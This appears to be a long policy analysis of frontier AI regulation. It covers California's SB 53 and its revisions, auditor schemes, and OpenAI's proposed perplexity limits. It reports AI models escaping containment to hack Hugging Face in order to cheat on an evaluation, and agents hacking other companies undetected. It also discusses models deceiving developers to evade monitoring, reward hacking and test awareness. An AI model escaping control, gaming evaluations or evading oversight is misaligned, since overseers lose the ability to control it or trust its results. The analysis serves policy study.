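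The administration itself suspended a leading American model in June when it thought the danger was great enough, so it cannot easily maintain that any such restriction would let China win the AI race. China also has its own registration system, and its developers remain serious competitors. The administration can fairly reply that a pause of a few weeks reveals little about a system that might delay every release for months. It can also reply that China's registration rules do not cover internal research, so an American law on internal testing would go further. The burden of such a law would depend on its length and detail. A duty to keep dangerous tests off the open internet would probably take far less time to meet than a duty to obtain a licence.

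Not all AI companies are asking for delay. In October Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Anthropic's support weakens the claim that any binding duty would cripple the industry, but it doesn't prove that the rules are good, because a large developer may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more.

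### Regulatory debt

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart, both former congressional aides, think the government's trouble began long before ChatGPT. Programmers build up "technical debt" when they rush code to meet a deadline and new features then take longer to add. Ramzanali and Lenhart say governments build up "regulatory debt" in a similar way, by stretching statutes written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that suit a new technology.

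June's export order is the clearest case of a law being used for a new purpose. Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals, and the Commerce Department used them to withdraw a product because its safeguards were weak. Biden also repurposed a Korean War statute to collect safety test results. Both presidents got a quick result without establishing a settled rule.

The SEC's circuit breakers and China's chatbot rules also rested on old statutes, which did not cause such trouble. Congress had created the SEC to supervise stock exchanges. An old statute seems to work when the legislature has already made a regulator responsible for roughly the right industry, and no federal agency has had that responsibility for frontier AI.

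The same reasoning leads Ramzanali and Lenhart to doubt a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in the summer of 2026. He suggested an industry body for AI modelled on FINRA, the brokers' watchdog. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, although Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told the president that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and the SEC supervises it, and that an AI version would have neither such laws nor a supervising agency.

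One proposal is for Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data. Supporters argue for this breadth because AI companies depend on cloud computing, app stores and data markets that Congress never properly regulated either. A broad agency might save time in the long run. But Congress could not agree in 2026 on a much narrower bill, and adding competition and privacy would give more industries reasons to oppose it. A narrow law on frontier testing would add little to the backlog of unregulated issues if Congress wrote it with that aim, and the agency could take on more work later.

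### Deadlines with consequences

Kornbluh worries that an agency may be slow to carry out a law, or may not carry it out at all. Congress usually writes a general mandate and leaves the details to an agency, which may take years or lose interest when a new president appoints its leaders. She notes that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. So she would write specific duties into the statute, give the agency firm deadlines, and add default rules that take effect automatically if it misses them. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, which she praises, would give federal agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each.

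Her precedent is hazardous waste regulation. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write hazardous waste rules. The agency issued the main ones in 1980, about two years late. In the early 1980s its leaders were hostile to regulation, and Congress lost patience. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground, and gave the EPA a schedule for deciding what treatment would make each type acceptable. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule, which officials called a "hammer", applied.

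| Type of waste | EPA's deadline | What happened without a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| Wastes on a list taken from California's rules | 8 July 1987 | Ban on land disposal, with some limits set in the statute |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Landfill only at sites with modern safeguards, and only if the company certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste |
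| Second third | 8 June 1989 | The same restrictions |
| Final third, and anything still without a standard | 8 May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |

The hammers changed who gained from delay. Under an ordinary mandate, a company that dislikes regulation benefits from every month of delay, but under the 1984 law a chemical manufacturer would have had nowhere to put its waste once a ban took effect, so it wanted the EPA to finish on time. The agency issued the solvent and dioxin standards the day before the first ban would have taken effect. It missed some wastes in the first third, and the milder restrictions applied to those. It signed the last large set of standards on 8 May 1990, the final deadline.

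A deadline can make an agency decide, but it may decide badly. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down part of that last set because it let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating the poisons in them, and the EPA had to write replacements.

If the government misses a deadline on AI, the default could be either to allow a model's release or to keep it restricted. OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 under which a developer could release its model if the federal testing centre missed its deadline. A centre with $10 million a year would often be slow, and the developer would benefit from the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the centre's capacity allowed. Kornbluh's version would keep the restriction in place until the government had done its work. The European Union postponed its high-risk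 rules when the standards for them were late, whereas a hammer would have brought a simpler and stricter rule into force.

Congress would have to choose a default that people could tolerate. Suppose a law gave a regulator 180 days to write rules for containing dangerous tests, and banned running those tests on internet-connected machines until the rules were written. Developers could comply immediately by testing offline, as AISI did with OpenAI's models in November, though the tests would be less realistic. A default ban on releasing any new frontier model would cost companies far more, and they would lobby Congress to repeal it before the deadline.

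The EPA also had an easier task in one respect, because it could base its standards on treatments that engineers had already shown to work, such as incineration. A regulator writing a containment rule could similarly borrow from computer security. But AISI has warned that nobody can reliably show that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. If Congress set a deadline for a standard that guaranteed such a system's behaviour, the regulator would probably miss the deadline, and the default would become a ban lasting until researchers found a way to provide that guarantee.

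## California's frontier AI law: a quick law, a gap and a quick revision

California passed a law on frontier models while Congress was still debating whether states should have such laws. The state is well placed to enforce one. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco. In less than three years, the state vetoed a strict bill, passed a milder one, and began to revise it after a serious incident revealed a gap.

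### From the veto to a narrower law

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. According to the text on LegiPlex, the bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and let the state's attorney general read the audit reports. If a violation caused serious harm, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

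The legislature passed the bill that August, although eight Californian members of Congress had intervened in the state's debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to CalMatters (2025), he argued that it would limit innovation. He also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. Its "trust but verify" approach lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose enough for others to check. Three weeks later Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the advice (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it exactly a year after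 the veto and 104 days after the final report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

That was quick for a statute, but less so if ChatGPT's release was the warning. California's duties began 37 months after that release, five months later than the European Union's first duties on general-purpose models. However, California could fine companies from the first day, while the Union could not do so until August 2026.

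Wiener got his law by giving up much of what companies had opposed. A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' safety plans. The bill still required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

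### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes by giving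 expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

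All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's records law, but the office will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027.

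The statute forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing them. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is little help if the danger involves no violation of the law, because it protects people who report violations.

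The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and only the attorney general can sue for it. More usefully, the statute makes a company's published promises enforceable, because the company can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about it. But the company writes the framework and can later weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

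SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, like those Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted for gene splicing in 1977.

### Why the break-in did not count

The law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily. The state said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which must be one of these:

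- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

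The break-in was clearly a loss of control, but nobody was killed or hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's duty therefore depends on whether the models' behavior counts as deception, which is arguable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. A prosecutor could argue that models that escape a test to cheat on it are deceiving the company that set it, and that OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an escape. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier is not deception, and that stealing test answers does not show a higher risk of fifty deaths.

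Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported. That seems more accurate than saying none did, given the wording on deception. But a company with 15 days to decide whether to report itself will tend to read an unclear duty narrowly, and in this case the state did too.

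The drafters had foreseen danger during internal use, so the statute requires frameworks to address models that evade oversight inside the company, and incident reports must state whether the model was in internal use. California's gap is therefore narrower than the European Union's disputed exemption for testing. Companies had to plan for an escape but usually had to report one only if somebody was hurt. If OpenAI had broken a containment promise in its framework, the attorney general might still have had a case. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, relays Politico's report that the incident fell outside the enforcement rules as well as the disclosure rules.

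SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Its list of incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in raised the risk of such a harm, and the bill would have applied only if one of the models had passed its thresholds for computing power and cost.

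It is more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its shutdown requirement would have helped only once somebody noticed that the models had escaped, and according to Newsom's executive order, some agents had been hacking other companies undetected for months. The yearly audits might have found weak containment beforehand, but only if an auditor in early 2026 had thought to look for it.

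Wiener told Pho that signing the narrower law was a mistake. Newsom has since called the veto "the right decision at the time", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). In 2024 it was reasonable to oppose the bill's penalties and the duties it imposed before training, since the dangers were still mostly hypothetical. The case against compulsory reports of near misses was much weaker, because they would have been a small burden and would have shown the state whether the dangers were still hypothetical.

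### How a compute threshold ages

SB 53 has another possible gap, in the compute threshold that defines a frontier model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the number of training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. The developer chooses both figures before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply, whereas it can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford so much computing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepted the threshold as a first filter that is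 easy to apply, but recommended that officials also consider risk evaluations and a model's effects.

The law's threshold counts operations, but developers keep learning to get more ability from the same number of operations. Suppose they need only a third as many each year to reach a given level of ability. They could then match a model that was exactly at the threshold in January 2026 with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that. The law would cover neither of the later models, though both would be as capable as the first.

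This has already begun. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore could not reliably tell which models the law covered.

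SB 53 may still cover some of these models. The statute adds up the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first and 4 × 10²⁵ in later training is a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The models fall outside the law if Anthropic's totals follow the statute's method, but some may be covered if the totals leave out any of this computing, such as the training of an earlier version on which a model was built. The statute does not specify whether to count the computing that went into a larger model whose answers a smaller one learned from, which is a common way to make a cheap model capable.

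The law covers Anthropic as long as it has trained, or started to train, one model above the line, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that it has. But the requirements for frameworks, release reports and incident reports apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model below the line escaped and injured someone, the law would encourage Anthropic to report the incident but not require it. The whistleblower rules are broader and cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. A company that kept all its models below 10²⁶ would have no duties under the law, however capable the models were.

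Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would restore the original coverage for about two years if the computing needed falls by two-thirds a year. The European Union uses the lower figure, and its Commission can also add a model based on its abilities. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first review due by 1 January 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident failed first, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model.

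### The revision in 2026

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an executive who thinks stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays", which a smaller company might not survive. The request was also narrow, defining serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover the agents' takeover of the German-language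 wiki.

The state's response came in several steps, most of which still bind no AI company.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since OpenAI's announcement | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom signs two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405 | September | Less than 60 | Law, but the state will set up the schemes during 2027 |
| Executive order | 18 September | 59 | Binds state agencies only |
| Carnegie Endowment report | 10 November | 112 | Advice |
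| Governor's plan | 18 November | 120 | Recommendations to the legislature |
| AB 1 and SB 27 | 7 December | 139 | Bills |

The executive order gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on several changes, including a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

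While the agencies were working, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues. They defend SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it makes companies produce the information that later laws will need. But they want California to get better information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their defence holds for the published frameworks, but the summer's evidence about incidents came largely from what companies disclosed voluntarily.

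The governor's plan goes much further than SB 53. Under the plan, described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Like the SEC's trading pauses, a shutdown order would let officials act before they understood the cause of the emergency. They would still have to know that something had happened, so the power depends on better incident reports.

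Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on the recommendations that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, introduced AB 1 on the first day of the new legislative session. The bill would make developers report loss-of-control incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also lower the threshold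 for catastrophic risk from more than fifty deaths or serious injuries to one. A company would count as a large developer if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research, even if it had not yet sold anything.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, which would let the state limit the computing that companies use for frontier research. Both bills would partly or wholly lapse if Congress overrode state laws on AI development.

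California has therefore produced a detailed revision within five months of the incident, but it is not binding. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI's announcement. If time horizons kept doubling at METR's latest rate, they would grow about 28-fold in that period. The legislature can make a bill effective immediately if two-thirds of each chamber agree. In early December, Newsom said he planned another order to start the administrative work before the bills pass. This would save time afterwards but place no requirements on developers.

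### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's legislature approved its bill in June 2025, before California's did, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

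AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey thinks this is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can revise detailed rules. A company can update its framework when its models change, and is still legally required to follow it.

The argument works for frameworks, but the usefulness of an incident report depends on how well the statute defines an incident, and statutory definitions become outdated like any other detailed rule. Companies gain from having similar laws in three large states, but a state that copies a definition also copies its mistakes and has to correct them separately.

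### Licensed auditors and regulatory markets

An agency that writes technical rules slowly could let outside specialists do part of the work. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a full system of this kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
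2. A public agency licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it.
3. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, and can choose which.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests the company's products and inspects its work.
5. The agency checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators could change a test in a week, without a public comment period, and could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. They would also compete with one another to find cheaper and better methods. The public agency would still decide how much risk to accept, a political decision that changes less often than the technology.

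The design depends on whether the government can measure the result, as it can by counting car crashes. With frontier AI, if no catastrophe has happened, two private regulators could both have a perfect record even though one had checked almost nothing. The government would have to judge them by something more frequent, such as near misses or weaknesses that a second tester finds.

California has adopted part of the idea. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which will review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Under the executive order, the state must publish the application rules for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete its preparations for the auditors by 1 December 2027. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a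 verification organisation or an auditor. The governor's November plan, on which Hadfield advised, would add that obligation. For now, California has the second step of Hadfield and Clark's system but not the third.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

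OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An evaluator who sees internal work could notice an escape during testing long before a law required anyone to report it, and could check whether the company was following its published framework. That is an improvement on a few days with a finished model, but the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluator's power. Examiners work for the government, a bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish, and the company decides whether the arrangement continues. A delay in publication could also matter a great deal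 if the finding concerned a model about to go on sale.

### Whether auditors would be captured

Critics of private auditing worry that auditors will come to serve the companies they inspect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. If AI companies chose and paid their own regulators, those regulators would face the same temptation to please them.

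The pool of experts is also small. METR has staff inside both companies. The Carnegie report lists a writer who now works for Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI and another writer who has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. An evaluator who may later want a job at a company has a reason to soften criticism of it, though these ties don't prove bias, and officials need people who know the industry.

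Hadfield and Clark answer that a private regulator would have more to lose by pleasing one client than by angering it, because it could lose its licence and, with it, all its clients. This deterrent works only if the agency catches lax inspections, so the agency would need enough technical staff to repeat some of the tests. Public regulators can also be too lenient with the companies they oversee. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft.

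There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported that a factory met the legal limit. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to make such false reports, and the factories cut their pollution.

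AB 1 would adopt one of these reforms by having the state assign evaluators to large developers. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can test a frontier model. Repeating the measurements would also be harder. An inspector can put a second probe in the same chimney, but a second team testing an AI model needs the same deep access as the first, and the model may detect that it is being tested both times.

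## Two proposals: slower AI or faster regulators

The European Union, China, Britain, the United States and California have all tried to govern frontier models without limiting how fast companies build them. Governments could instead limit AI development to a pace that oversight can match, or give regulators AI tools so that they can keep up. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a version of the first idea, and several financial regulators have started on the second.

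### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before its models passed each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

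Altman and Brockman's reasoning is close to Pearl's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its designers had given it exactly the right goals. Pearl did not know what a committee could do about such a machine, and Altman and Brockman propose not building one until somebody knows.

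They suggest defining the limit by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other training methods mainly harness that intelligence.

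### How perplexity works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To test it, engineers take text it has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

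perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Engineers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Suppose a test sentence has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01)/4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. This is about as good as choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

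According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. He wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Small differences in perplexity can therefore accompany large differences in ability.

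Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses fall to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length his proposal that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Another fall of the same size would bring OpenAI to about 0.70, so the limit would have to come soon.

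Perplexity sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it can track improvement for longer than AISI's cyber ranges could. A company can also measure it before the model has learned to use tools or act on its own. But the score does not show where danger begins, so a limit at 0.70 would be an educated guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

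Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy to fix, since everyone could divide by the number of characters instead, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

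### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's own losses and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His first point is that loss does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. 机器之心 reports the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

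| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A cap near GPT-4's level would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until 2026.

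This objection is convincing, and lawyers had foreseen the problem. In January 2025, when reasoning models were new, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining was the way to make AI more capable. The relation between loss and ability is also unstable. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's losses had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but improvement in its capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

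A cap might still slow progress considerably. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, covers open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If time horizons slowed by the same factor, which is a further assumption, their doubling time would go from 3.6 months to about seven, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025. Legislators did not keep up at that rate either, but time horizons would grow elevenfold over two years instead of a hundredfold.

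Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game a limit on loss. A developer could change how it ends a training run, or add other training goals, so that the model predicts text slightly worse but works just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers don't choose a model for how well it predicts text, so a worse score would hardly hurt the developer. By contrast, to lower a score on a broad set of useful tasks, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy. An evaluator inside the company might notice an odd training choice that a regulator who received only the final number would miss.

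The third objection is that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to maximise points instead of doing what its developer wanted. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. In an automated audit, the score for misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan called the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested.

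OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretraining lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve too. AISI has found that supervision is already weakening, so his confidence seems premature. Nobody yet has good evidence on which route is more dangerous, so a cap that favours one could steer companies towards the worse of the two.

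OpenAI had partly answered Kaplan's objections in advance. They count against a cap on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as models' performance.

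Using several measures would make the limit harder to game, but a company could more easily dispute whether it had crossed the limit. A rule could avoid some of those disputes by requiring the company to stop when any one measure reached its limit.

### Who would enforce a limit

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits," which is harsh but fairly describes its present effect. Altman has suggested developing the idea through the White House accord, which is itself a set of promises.

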